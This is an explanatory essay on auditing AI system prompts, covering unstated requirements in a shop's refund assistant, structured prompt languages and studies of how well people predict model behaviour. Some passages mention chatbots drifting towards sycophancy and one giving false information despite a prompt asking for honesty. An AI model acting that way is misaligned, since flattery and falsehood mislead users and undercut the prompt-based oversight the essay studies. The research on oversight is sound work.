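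Someone who looked for this gap by testing the assistant might need a lot of conversations. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, give a formula for the number of examples a developer has to inspect to find a missing requirement:

N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − r × v × n)

Here s is the desired chance of finding the requirement, r is the share of examples to which it applies, v is how often the model violates it in those examples, and n is the chance that the developer notices a violation. If a requirement applies to 20% of examples, the model violates it in half of those, and the developer notices every violation, the developer needs 29 examples for a 95% chance of finding it. If the requirement applies only to requests that are verified, late and small, and these make up 5% of the shop's requests, the number rises to 119 with the other values unchanged.

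### What the table leaves open

The table doesn't show whether the manager left the gap on purpose. Perhaps she wanted the assistant to use its discretion with customers who had just missed the deadline, or she never thought about them. If she says staff should decide, adding one line closes the gap.

The word "verified" is a larger problem. The assistant may be able to check an order by looking it up and comparing it with the customer's login, but if it sees only the customer's messages, "verified" may just mean that the customer sounded convincing. The three rules are the same in both situations, so a reviewer needs the tool descriptions and some knowledge of what the tools return to tell which one applies. Even a match between order and login would prove little if a thief had hijacked the account.

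A true-or-false condition can also put very different customers in the same row. "Delivered within 30 days" is false both for a parcel that arrived six weeks ago and for one that never arrived. The customer who received nothing has the stronger claim, but would also fall into the gap if the order cost £100 or less.

Finally, the table treats each request separately. A customer who wants £240 could ask for £80 three times, and each request would qualify for payment. The manager could prevent this by adding an invariant that total refunds on an order must not exceed £100 without staff approval. A reviewer who checks only the eight rows would have no reason to ask for this rule.

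### Rules and reasons

The table also omits the reason for the £100 limit. The manager may fear fraud, or her payment provider may charge more for large transfers, or she may hope that customers will give up while they wait for a member of staff. Any of these purposes would produce the same rule and the same eight rows.

A stated reason helps a reader with cases that the rules don't cover. If the limit exists because of fraud, three £80 requests from one account should probably go to staff. If it exists because of transfer charges, the manager might not mind three small payments. A later editor can also use a stated reason to decide when to delete a rule, which would have helped with the rule about goblins in Codex's prompt.

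Hoare hoped that proofs would help to explain "not only what is happening but why". His "why" concerns how a program's steps produce its result. A proof would not show why anyone wanted a limit of £100, because a program can enforce a greedy policy just as correctly as a generous one.

A stated reason gives an auditor more direct evidence of the author's purpose than a rule does, but it is also easier to fake. If the assistant follows the rule, customers with large claims will wait for a person, and the shop will pay for that person's time. A sentence about protecting customers from fraud may change nothing in ordinary cases, so an author who expects an audit can add it at no cost to the shop.

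A stated reason is most useful when a reader compares it with the rules. Suppose the prompt says that staff must approve refunds over £100 to protect customers from fraud, but also tells the assistant to offer store credit first and not to mention that staff can approve a cash refund. Those last two instructions save the shop money and do nothing to prevent fraud. An auditor would have good grounds to doubt the stated reason, and would not have had them if the prompt had given only the £100 limit. A match between the reason and the rules is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a £100 limit is consistent with both an honest concern about fraud and a wish to discourage customers from pursuing refunds. To tell which is more likely, the auditor would need evidence from outside the prompt, such as the shop's record of fraud losses.

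### How well do models guess what a prompt leaves out?

There would be little point in writing everything down if a capable model filled the gaps sensibly. Yang and colleagues tested how far models do this. One of their examples is a travel assistant whose prompt sets the tone and forbids bookings but doesn't require the assistant to mention visas.

Researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. They then built prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, ran them on three models and measured how often the outputs met each requirement, stated or not. Another model did most of the checking, and its verdicts on a sample agreed with a person's 95.6% of the time.

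The models often guessed well. In 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement in more than 98% of their outputs. But the rate depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

| Kind of requirement | Share guessed when unstated |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Found in existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Found by examining models' mistakes | 21.5% |

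The low figure for conditional requirements matters most here, because a precondition is what makes a requirement conditional. Prompt authors also seem to leave these requirements out. Conditional requirements made up 40% of the full list, but only 14.3% (3 of 21) of those that Yang and colleagues took from existing prompts. Those 21 came from a handful of prompts, so the exact percentage means little. Still, the two results together suggest that authors often write down what a model would have done anyway and omit the special cases where it needs instructions.

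The guesses were also unstable. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements the prompt contained, performance on an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much as performance on a stated one. When they compared successive versions of the same models, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly double the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o, between May and August 2024, made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text.

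A company can therefore lose a behaviour it relied on when the model is updated, even if its prompt stays the same. Comparing the old and new prompts would not reveal the loss. If the prompt had stated the requirement, the update might still have harmed performance, but a reviewer would have known what to test.

The rate varies by task: in two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the models guessed only 25.1% of unstated requirements, compared with 41.1%. All of these models are now old, and the stronger models in the study guessed more, so current ones probably do better. That can help the shop only up to a point, because a model may infer that a refund policy should have a deadline, but it can't work out from general ability that this manager chose 30 days.

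### Can people learn to write requirements down?

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised experiment with 30 people with little experience of writing prompts, reported in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*. Participants saw examples of a working application, such as a customised game of noughts and crosses or a travel assistant, and had to write a prompt to reproduce it. The score combined how many of the application's requirements the prompt stated correctly with how well the resulting program or chatbot matched the original.

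Half of the participants then spent 40 minutes practising only how to state requirements. A chatbot pointed out requirements they had missed or got wrong. The training software also showed them what the worst reading of an ambiguous instruction could produce. For example, someone who wrote "Use keys to move pieces" for the falling-block game Tetris might see a version in which the pieces could move upwards. The other half watched an ordinary tutorial on prompting and practised with ChatGPT.

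The requirements group improved by 19.1 percentage points and the tutorial group by 0.7. Participants in the requirements group omitted 3.2 requirements on average, down from 5.6, though the number they wrote incorrectly or ambiguously rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. When Ma and colleagues ran the same prompts on o3-mini, a newer model, the requirements group's advantage grew. Clear requirements seem to have been more useful with the better model, though this is only one comparison.

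The result is encouraging for a short course, but the requirements group averaged only 41% after training, and the best participant reached 63%. The course also had people practice the skill that the graders scored, with feedback that the tutorial group didn't get, so some of the difference may come from the feedback rather than the focus on requirements.

The participants also had an easier task than authors do in practice, because they could find every requirement in the examples they were given. The shop's manager has no finished assistant to copy and has to work out what she wants while she writes. The experiment tested only writers, so it gives no direct evidence that an auditor would understand the longer prompts better, although an auditor can hardly check a requirement that the prompt leaves out.

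### Longer prompts

Writing requirements down makes prompts longer. After training, Ma and colleagues' requirements group wrote 796 characters on average, against 458 for the tutorial group. The added requirements can be a drawback because models follow them less reliably when a prompt contains many. Yang and colleagues found that models met 98.7% of requirements stated one at a time, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and a smaller model, Llama 3.3, met 79.7%.

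In 11.4% of pairs of requirements, adding one also reduced performance on the other by more than 5%. For example, models asked to make an explanation accessible to beginners became worse at describing how the code handled errors. A reader might anticipate that conflict, but the two instructions don't contradict each other, unlike Claude Code's instructions about its to-do tool.

Yang and colleagues therefore tried leaving out requirements on purpose. They used a search program to find which ones Llama 3.3 followed only when they were stated and which it followed by default. The resulting prompts were 41–45% shorter and improved performance by 3.8%. This is a sensible way to get better results, but it makes the prompt worse evidence of what its author wants. An auditor who finds nothing about visas can't tell whether the author forgot them or removed the line because the model mentioned them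 without it.

Developers should probably keep the full list of requirements in a separate document from the prompt. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers maintain such a list, test every requirement on it after each change to the prompt or model, and put only the necessary ones in the prompt. An auditor should then ask for the full list. This works when a company cooperates with an audit, but it doesn't help a user who has only a leaked prompt.

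Authors can also save their effort for the rules that matter. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* says added structure has to be justified by the stakes, by how often people will reuse the prompt, or by the model's ability to take actions. By that standard, the shop should spell out the conditions for sending money and can leave the choice of greeting to the model.

### Tables that look complete

Adding a line that sends all other cases to staff would fill the empty row in the refund table. The line would be reasonable, but it would make the table look finished even if the manager had never thought about late requests, lost parcels or faulty zips. The eight rows list every combination of only the three conditions she chose. If she also distinguished faulty goods from unwanted ones and gifts from ordinary purchases, there would be 32 rows. Ten conditions would make 1,024, too many to check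 by hand.

The shop's complaints might reveal which conditions are missing, but a more careful reading of the same three rules won't. In Yang and colleagues' study, 41.7% of the final requirements came from examining models' mistakes, more than from existing prompts or from brainstorming. These requirements were also among those that models were least likely to meet when the prompt didn't state them. Reviewers who want a better table should therefore look at some failed conversations first, even though this goes beyond a purely static audit.

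### Assumptions that go out of date

A well-known example of an outdated assumption in software is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Its guidance system reused unchanged code from Ariane 4. The code assumed that a number describing the rocket's horizontal motion would stay below 32,768, which was always true on Ariane 4. Beningo explains in an engineering blog that Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times faster, so the number passed the limit some 37 seconds after liftoff.

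In *Put it in the contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) used this $500 million loss to argue for design by contract, under which a component that depends on such a limit should state it as a written precondition. Other engineers disagreed in online discussions. Garlington pointed out that a line requiring the number to be no greater than some maximum would have given the team no new information. Eachus argued that good specifications existed, and that the real mistake was reusing the software on a new rocket without reviewing it.

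A written assumption gives reviewers a starting point, and a newcomer is more likely to question a limit that appears beside the code than one recorded in an old document or held in a colleague's memory. The critics are right, though, that writing an assumption down doesn't make anyone reread it. A prompt author can help by also recording what would make the assumption false. For the shop, the author might write, "This assumes that customers log in before they chat. Check it again if we start taking refund requests by email." A change of model should prompt the same review, since it can alter defaults that an unstated requirement depends on.

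### Authors who don't know their own assumptions

An author can only write down an assumption that she has noticed. The manager may have dealt with logged-in customers for so long that she has forgotten that some customers aren't logged in. Ma and colleagues expect this problem to persist as models improve, because a model with a strong default may not notice that anything is missing either. In their experiment, an automatic prompt-improving tool added a message for drawn games to some prompts that lacked one, but in 51 opportunities it never added the unusual instruction to cross out the winning squares.

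Questions about vague phrases in a system prompt need to reach the manager before the assistant goes live. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier research in which models responded to underspecified requests by hedging, refusing or asking for clarification. An assistant could ask customers what a vague phrase means, but asking about every one would soon become tiresome, and a customer who wants a refund is the wrong person to ask what the refund policy is.

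A model could help at that stage by listing candidate assumptions. In *Audit-of-Understanding*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025) had models list what the solution to a mathematical word problem depends on, mark each item as supported by the question or missing, and reason only from the supported items. This improved accuracy by up to 30% on one standard set of problems. The same gain may not appear with a refund policy, because it depends on facts about a particular shop, while a school maths problem usually contains everything needed to solve it. The manager would still find it easier to accept or reject listed assumptions than to recall her own unaided.

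A colleague can do the same job by reading every rule as unhelpfully as its words allow, as in the Tetris exercise. The colleague would pay £80 three times on the same order, accept a confident tone as verification, and tell a customer whose parcel never arrived that she had missed the 30-day deadline. The manager would object to each of these, and each objection points to an assumption she needs to write down.

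## Are structured specifications easier for people to check than prose?

In a long prose prompt, the conditions for one rule may be several paragraphs apart, so a colleague looking for ways to misread the rule first has to find them. A structured specification replaces free prose with fixed fields, a restricted form of English, a contract or code-like rules. Each condition then has a set place, so a reader should be able to see when one is missing. But research on structured prompts has mostly tested models and software, and experiments on people who read formal rules give reasons to be cautious about assuming that structure helps.

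### One refund rule in five forms

Requirements engineers, who write down what a system must do, use a range of formats. *Requirements-Based Test Generation* (2025), a survey, divides natural-language requirements into free text, templates and controlled natural language, which restricts grammar and vocabulary. Prompts can take any of these forms or look more like code.

The shop's rule for paying small refunds is short enough to write in each. In prose under a heading, it might be:

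```
REFUNDS
Pay up to £100 if the order is verified and arrived in the past 30 days.
```

Fixed fields separate the conditions from the action:

```
When: order verified; arrived in the past 30 days; refund of £100 or less
Do:   pay the refund
```

Controlled natural language keeps whole sentences but fixes their pattern. A well-known example is EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which Rolls-Royce developed. It has a template for each of six types of requirement, as *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026) explains. In the style of EARS, the rule becomes:

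```
While the order is verified and arrived in the past 30 days,
when the customer requests £100 or less, the assistant shall pay it.
```

A state machine lists the stages that a conversation can be in and what moves it from one stage to the next:

```
VERIFIED: if the order arrived in the past 30 days and refund <= £100, go to PAY
PAY: send the refund, then go to CLOSED
```

Finally, a programmer might write:

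```
if order.verified and order.days_since_delivery <= 30 and amount <= 100:
    pay_refund(order, amount)
```

| Form | What software can check | What a lay reader can check | What translation from prose may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose under headings | Little beyond length and missing headings | Whether the rule seems sensible | Nothing, since there is no translation |
| Fixed fields | Empty fields | Which conditions the author listed | Exceptions that fit no field |
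| Controlled natural language | Sentence patterns and undefined terms | The rule, after some practice with the pattern | Hedges such as "usually" |
| Contract or state machine | Stages with no way in or out, and events with no next step | One path at a time | Room for discretion |
| Code | Misspelt names, wrong types of value, results on test cases | The numbers, and perhaps the order of the checks | Units, reasons and the meaning of names |

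Translation can also add precision. "In the past 30 days" leaves it unclear whether a parcel that arrived exactly 30 days ago counts, and `<= 30` makes clear that it does. But the code omits the pound sign, and `verified` is now the name of a value that another program sets. A reader who might have asked how the shop verifies an order may see the code and assume that a programmer has dealt with it.

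All five versions still fail to cover the gap from the eight-case table, a verified request for a small sum that arrives after 30 days. If the shop's software ran the code, a late request would produce no payment, but a model that received the same lines in a prompt would have to decide what to do. The state machine makes the gap easiest to find, because software can list every combination of stage and event that has no next step. A reviewer would then see the late request without having to think of it.

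Fields can also prompt writers to include things they might not think of. Volere, another requirements format, includes a rationale and acceptance criteria, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng et al., 2025). If a shop used a rationale field for its £100 limit, a reader would see either the reason for the limit or an empty field.

The usual argument for structured formats is partly that software can process them more easily. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026) describes how templates make text less free but more regular, which helps software extract test cases. This doesn't imply that a person will find more of the faults in a templated specification than in prose.

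### Three languages for prompts

*When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes CNL-P, or Controlled Natural Language for Prompts, which lies between restricted English and code. A CNL-P prompt has labelled sections for the assistant's role, constraints, data types, variables and steps. The text inside the sections is mostly ordinary English, but the prompt's writer has to declare what kind of value each variable holds. In a refund assistant, for example, the amount would be a number and the decision might have to be "pay", "escalate" or "ask for proof".

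These declarations allow a linter, a program that looks for mistakes in a text without running it, to check the prompt. In one example, a fitness assistant accepts users from the regions US, CA, AU, UK and IN, but one user's stored record has the region JP. The linter caught this error, but a language model that checked the same prompt missed it and objected to something correct. On 47 test cases with errors, the linter was right every time, and GPT-4o, now an old model, was right 76.6% of the time.

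The errors were of 14 kinds, which Xing and colleagues modelled on the mistakes that programming tools catch. The perfect score is good evidence that the linter does what they designed it to do, but a prompt can pass and still be wrong. The linter would catch a refund amount stored as text, but not a limit of £1,000 that should have been £100. It also isn't fully mechanical, because it uses a language model to analyse the section that contains the assistant's steps.

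Xing and colleagues also built a tool that converts prose into CNL-P with a language model, and their own examples show that the conversion can change a prompt's meaning. One prose prompt asks the model to act as a do-it-yourself expert and ends with the user's first request, for help with an outdoor seating area. The converted prompt puts this request in a DISPLAY command, which CNL-P uses for messages that the assistant shows to the user. If the assistant followed the command literally, it would begin by asking the user for help with a seating area. The command is grammatical, so a check of grammar and types would likely accept it.

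The same conversion has an empty constraints section, so a reader can see at a glance that the author set no limits on the assistant. The lack of limits is easy to overlook in the original paragraph.

The fitness assistant's prose prompt tells the model to share only safe and verified health tips. The CNL-P version keeps that wording but puts it under the label FORBID, which, taken literally, forbids the assistant from sharing safe tips. Most readers will guess the intended meaning, but they have to ignore the structure to do so.

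*FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025) describes a method for writing prompts as state machines. The prompt writer specifies seven things, whose initials form the method's name: final states, agents, states, triggers, roles, the initial state and constraints. The worked example is a maths tutor for kindergarten children. A child chooses easy or hard problems, answers one, and then enters MORE for another at the same level or CHANGE to switch levels.

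Jin wrote the tutor's prompt at four levels of explicitness. The shortest version has three instructions and leaves the model to work out when to wait and when to mark an answer. The longest numbers every action, includes an instruction to wait for each answer, and ends with a list of critical rules. One of these rules requires the tutor to repeat the valid options whenever the child gives an invalid command, meaning anything except MORE or CHANGE. Another forbids departing from the workflow.

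A reader of the longest version can work out that if a child types "stop", the tutor will ask for MORE or CHANGE again. Jin describes the tutoring as indefinite, so the missing exit was probably deliberate, but a parent might object to it. The shortest version has no exit either, though most people would assume the tutor stops when a child asks it to.

The extra rules in the longest version gave readers more to check, and also gave the author more chances to make a mistake. Taken literally, its rule on invalid commands applies to the word EASY, which the tutor asks for at the start, and to every answer to a maths problem, because none of these is MORE or CHANGE. The shortest version doesn't have this fault.

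POML, Microsoft's Prompt Orchestration Markup Language, is closer to a tool for laying out a web page. *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes HTML-like tags that mark the assistant's role, its task, examples, documents and tables. An editor underlines errors such as a missing attribute and shows a preview of the finished prompt. A tag can contain any text, so the refund assistant's original sentence, with its "reasonable" and "large", would pass every check inside a task tag.

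Also, a program converts a POML file into the prompt that the model receives, and the file can contain loops and conditions. One example includes a document only if it is smaller than 10 kilobytes. An auditor would therefore want to see both the file, to learn when each passage appears, and some finished prompts, to learn what the model receives.

### What the designers tested

All three papers contain claims about human readers, but the main tests were of something else.

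| Language | Claim about readers | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| CNL-P | Native speakers understand its sentences without training | Models' accuracy on six tasks, the linter's accuracy, and ratings of converted prompts by GPT-4o and six people |
| FASTRIC | Explicit prompts let people audit the logic of an interaction | How closely three models followed the tutor's procedure in 240 runs |
| POML | Tags reduce ambiguity for models and people | Models' accuracy with different layouts, and seven people's use of the language for set tasks |

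The CNL-P ratings come closest to a test of readability. Four people with programming experience and two without, from education and business, rated 30 prompts as low, medium or high on several qualities. Each prompt appeared in CNL-P and in two simpler templates, RISEN and RODES. Nobody rated the prose originals, so the study can't show whether CNL-P is easier to read than prose.

The two raters without a technical background gave CNL-P lower scores for readability. They found its structure visually clearer, but needed more time to understand what the types and variables were for. Two people are too few to support a general conclusion, but their difficulty seems to conflict with the claim that no training is needed. The scoring guide also defined readability mainly by how easily an LLM could interpret the prompt.

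The programmers said that their scores for two other qualities, modularity and ease of maintenance, generally depended on a format's internal structure and didn't change with the content of the prompt. Such scores are reasonable for comparing formats, but they are no evidence that the raters would notice a missing rule.

In the POML study, seven people spent about 90 minutes each on tasks such as rewriting a plain prompt with tags or drawing data from a spreadsheet. Most finished the simpler tasks, and five could imagine using POML in their work. People who knew HTML or similar languages found it intuitive, but one who didn't know HTML well didn't realize that attributes need quotation marks. Zhang and colleagues measured how well people could write POML, and didn't ask anyone to find a fault in someone else's prompt.

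### People who check formal rules

Better evidence about readers comes from formal methods, the branch of computing that specifies systems in mathematical logic. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could tell if a set of rules would keep a simulated player safe and let it win a game of capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes what must be true and when. A rule might require the player to avoid a certain square throughout the first 20 steps, or to reach the flag at some point during them.

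The 62 participants included members of the public and researchers in formal methods. After reading instructions and answering practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 specifications. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win. If participants judged a specification invalid, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy it or some plan could satisfy it and still lose.

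Suppose the rules are to avoid the opponent and reach the flag. A player who follows these sensible-sounding rules may well win, but the specification is invalid because it doesn't require the player to carry the flag home, which is also necessary to win. The shop's three rules were incomplete for much the same reason.

On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, usually giving it even when a specification allowed the player to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

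This bias is especially bad for an auditor, whose job is to find the specifications that fail. Someone checking a refund rule might likewise imagine an honest customer with a recent order, see that the rule gives the right result, and move on.

Participants saw the rules as formulas, as English text with indented lines, or as a decision tree. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in working out what the rules allow, not just in reading the symbols. However, the English text was a direct translation of the formula, so it isn't the kind of prose a manager would write in a prompt.

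Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that describe temporal logic specifications as understandable to people. None tested this on anyone other than their own authors. Research on prompt languages has started to make similar claims without testing them on other people.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied a related language called linear temporal logic (LTL). They began the work after a speaker introducing LTL at a research talk made a mistake that neither he nor an audience with some knowledge of the subject noticed. Over four rounds, with groups of 90, 57 and 11 students and 29 researchers, they asked people to translate formulas into English, translate English into formulas, and decide whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. People made errors in all three tasks, and made the most when writing formulas from English.

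Part of the difficulty is that a formula must state details that readers of English fill in themselves. One exercise began with an English sentence of the form "if A is ever true, B must always be true". For example, a shop might have the rule "If we ever flag a customer for fraud, staff must always approve her refunds." Most people would take "always" to mean from then on. A word-for-word translation into LTL is F(flagged) → G(staff approval), where F means "at some point" and G means "at all times". If she is ever flagged, this formula requires staff approval from the beginning, even before the flag. The shop needs G(flagged → G(staff approval)), which requires approval only from the moment of the flag.

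These two formulas look much alike, and a manager who can't read either has to trust whoever wrote them. A lay reader could easily have approved the English sentence before the translator introduced the fault. The people who understand the shop's policy therefore need a way to check the formula as well as the original sentence.

### Training, plain language and examples

Training helps, but apparently slowly. In the STL study, people who knew more about formal methods scored higher, though the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

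Siu and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Vinter and others, computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, often used everyday reasoning in place of logic, particularly when the formulas referred to real things. Years of experience predicted accuracy best, while short courses helped people to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly. In a separate study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students taking a course on specification did better. They were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations, which are the closest of the three to an auditor's search for missing cases.

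A refund policy refers to customers, parcels and fraud, so readers will probably bring their everyday assumptions to it in any format.

Plain-language explanations have had more encouraging results. In *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), software practitioners judged requirements that an automated system derived from legal text, first without an explanation and then with one. With the explanation, their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.29 to 4.17, and their confidence in acting on the requirements rose from 2.44 to 3.42. The rate at which they identified concerns, such as ambiguities and awkward cases, rose from 40.0% to 59.2%.

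The last figure is the most relevant, because an auditor needs to find problems. But each person saw the explanation second, so some of the rise may have come from taking another look. Greater confidence isn't clearly an improvement either, given how confident the STL experts were in their wrong answers. An explanation can also be wrong. If the shop's manager reads only a smooth summary of the faulty fraud rule, she may approve the formula without learning what it requires.

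Worked examples might help more, because they let people judge results without interpreting the notation. A manager who can't read code can still say whether the shop should refund the £80 coat with the broken zip eight weeks after the sale. If her decision differs from the program's output, one of them is wrong. Siu and colleagues propose, but didn't test, showing readers example runs next to the rules, or asking them which of several specifications is valid so that they can't just approve the one in front of them. Examples cover only the cases somebody chose, so they work best alongside a search for cases with no rule.

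### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared how many faults people found in the same rules written as an ordinary prose prompt and as a structured one. So there is no direct evidence yet on whether structure makes a system prompt easier to audit.

The formal-methods results apply only partly to structured prompts. Readers of a refund table would probably be right more than 45% of the time, because STL requires people to imagine every possible sequence of moves, while a simple refund rule concerns one decision. Fixed fields in English are also much easier to learn than logic. The results are more relevant to prompts like the FASTRIC tutor, where readers must follow a conversation through several stages. The tendency to approve probably applies more widely, since it also appeared in the Z research and in Siu and colleagues' reanalysis of the LTL data. But it may be just as strong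 with prose, which none of these experiments tested.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant faults in some prompts, such as a missing case, two conflicting rules or an outdated assumption, and leave others sound. They would write each prompt as both prose and a structured specification, assign readers at random, and record the faults found, the false alarms and the readers' confidence. Readers should include people who know the business but not programming. The hard part would be translating the prompts without repairing the planted faults or adding new ones, as the FORBID label did.

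Until someone tests whether people find structured specifications easier to check than prose, the case for structure is strongest where software can do some of the checking. For example, software can list the cases that no rule covers, and that list is useful whether or not people read tables better than paragraphs. The advantage of prose is that a lawyer, a customer or a new employee can object to it without first learning a notation. Many objections to a prompt are about whether a rule is fair, which no linter can judge.

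The shop could reasonably put the conditions for paying money in a table and keep the reasons and the advice on tone in prose, provided that each rule appears in only one place. Asking a colleague whether the rules look right invites her to say yes, which participants in the STL study did too often. It would be better to ask her to find a customer for whom the rules would give the wrong result.

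## Can a reader predict what the model will do?

A colleague checking whether the refund rules would treat any customer wrongly relies on her own reading of them. The model may apply the rules differently or fail to follow some of them, so her search depends on how well she can predict its behaviour from the text. Researchers have tested people's predictions about models in small experiments and compared one assistant's conversations, turn by turn, with its system prompt.

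### People who predicted their own chatbots

For *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) recruited 80 people online in the United States and asked them to design a chatbot that would give emotional support in difficult times. Each participant wrote a system prompt of at least 100 characters. Before chatting with the bot, they predicted where it would fall on eight scales from 0 to 10, such as unempathetic to empathetic. One scale ran between honesty and sycophancy, which means flattering users or telling them what they want to hear. These conditions favoured accurate prediction, because participants were judging prompts they had just written and knew what they wanted.

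The eight scales have two ends each, which makes 16 traits, but none of the prompts registered as toxic, leaving 15 to analyse. For all 15, participants who predicted more of a trait tended to have prompts that scored higher on it, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. But the predicted levels were significantly off for 11 of the 15.

| Prediction | Traits |
|---|---|
| Too high | Empathetic, encouraging, factual, honest, funny, casual, antisocial |
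| Too low | Sycophantic, formal, serious, respectful |
| No significant error | Unempathetic, social, hallucinatory, discouraging |

Karny and colleagues see an optimism bias in these errors: people overestimate the model's good traits and underestimate its bad ones. The errors on honesty and sycophancy fit that explanation, but the largest error by far was on seriousness, which they class as neutral. The 11 errors also overlap, since funny and serious are two ends of one scale, as are casual and formal.

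The "actual" levels didn't come from the conversations. Karny and colleagues calculated them from activations, the numbers inside a model that change as it processes text. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, respond to the same situations under instructions to be empathetic and under instructions to be cold. They averaged the activations for each set of responses and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, b, that represents the direction of empathy inside the model. To score a participant's prompt, they took the activations at its last token (a word or part of a word), called them a, and calculated:

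s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

This measures how far a points in the direction of b. If each list had only two numbers, with a = (2, 1) and b = (3, 4), the score would be (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. Finally, they divided each positive score by the highest score they could get from prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible, which made 1 the top of the scale.

The score is therefore a prediction that a machine makes from the prompt. To validate it, Karny and colleagues had another model write prompts that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 5, and checked whether the scores rose with the levels. They did so closely for empathy and formality, moderately for sycophancy and weakly for hallucination. This shows that the score reflects what a prompt asks for, but it is weaker evidence of how a chatbot will behave ten minutes into a conversation with an upset user.

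The size of the errors also depends on how participants' ratings are converted to the measured scale. A participant who chose 9 for empathy may have meant "very kind", while a measured 0.9 means nearly as empathetic as the most extreme prompt the researchers could generate. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion might have made the predictions look too extreme. The correlations depend much less on it, so people can probably tell which of two prompts will produce a warmer chatbot, but the study doesn't reliably show how badly they misjudge the amount of warmth.

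After making their predictions, 42 of the participants saw their prompt's scores in a chart, and the other 38 did not. Because the predictions came first, the study couldn't show whether the chart would have made them more accurate. By the end, the two groups were about equally confident that they could foresee unintended behaviour, had revised their prompts about equally often and had built similar chatbots. Those who saw the chart liked it, and they trusted their chatbots more than the other group did, at 5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale. That difference was only just significant, and trust had not risen significantly more in one group than in the other. If the chart did increase trust, that is a concern for an oversight tool, because there was no sign that it improved understanding.

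The chart did give at least one participant a useful warning. They had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that neither scored highly, and then received false information from the chatbot.

### Explanations and confidence

A reviewer could also ask a model to explain itself. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict what a model will say next. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. In a second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

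With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or two more correct predictions per hundred, on questions where random guessing would get about half right. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help, and accuracy rose by as much as six percentage points on some kinds of follow-up question. But they also describe how a persuasive explanation can lead people away from a correct guess. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

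The experiment concerned answers to factual questions, and participants had no system prompt to read, so it is only indirect evidence about auditing prompts. It still suggests caution about asking a model how it will interpret a phrase such as "reasonable refund requests", because a fluent reply could make the reviewer much more confident in her prediction without making it much more accurate.

### A career adviser checked against its own prompt

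The most detailed comparison of a prompt with a deployed system is *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), released in September 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference. The system was an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o that led young adults through four days of reflection on their careers. Participants chose a career goal on the first day, an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it on the second, and three concrete steps on the third. On the fourth, they imagined their future selves and the people who would support them.

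Soh and colleagues had already tested the agent in a randomised trial against a plain survey form that asked nearly the same questions and was far cheaper to run. They ran the trial first with 165 students and then with a national online sample, of whom 224 finished. In the larger run, people who talked with the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans, and slightly more doubtful, than people who filled in the form. The effects were small, with standardised coefficients between 0.04 and 0.08, but they ran counter to the programme's aim of helping people settle on a career.

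To find out why, Nepal and colleagues examined every conversation with the agent, a total of 17,930 turns from 185 people. The trial team had rewritten the system prompt between the two runs but kept the same model, so Nepal and colleagues could also see which behaviours changed when an instruction changed. The participants also changed, from students to a broader group, so the differences between the runs can't all be attributed to the prompt.

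Nepal and colleagues listed nine things the agent might do in a turn, including praising, challenging, giving advice and pressing for a decision. A turn could contain several. They counted something as a challenge only if it introduced a doubt or counterpoint that the participant had not raised. If a participant voiced a worry and the agent asked to hear more, they classed that as a follow-up question. They also rated how sure participants sounded about their plans, from 1 ("maybe something with art") to 5 (a plain statement of intent).

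Two people then independently coded the same 100 agent turns and 100 participant turns. They agreed well on ten of the twelve things they recorded, with a kappa of at least 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but kappa for challenge was only 0.34. Kappa is lower for rare events even when coders seldom disagree. The published figures imply that the two disagreed about challenge on about seven of the 100 turns and agreed that it occurred in just a few.

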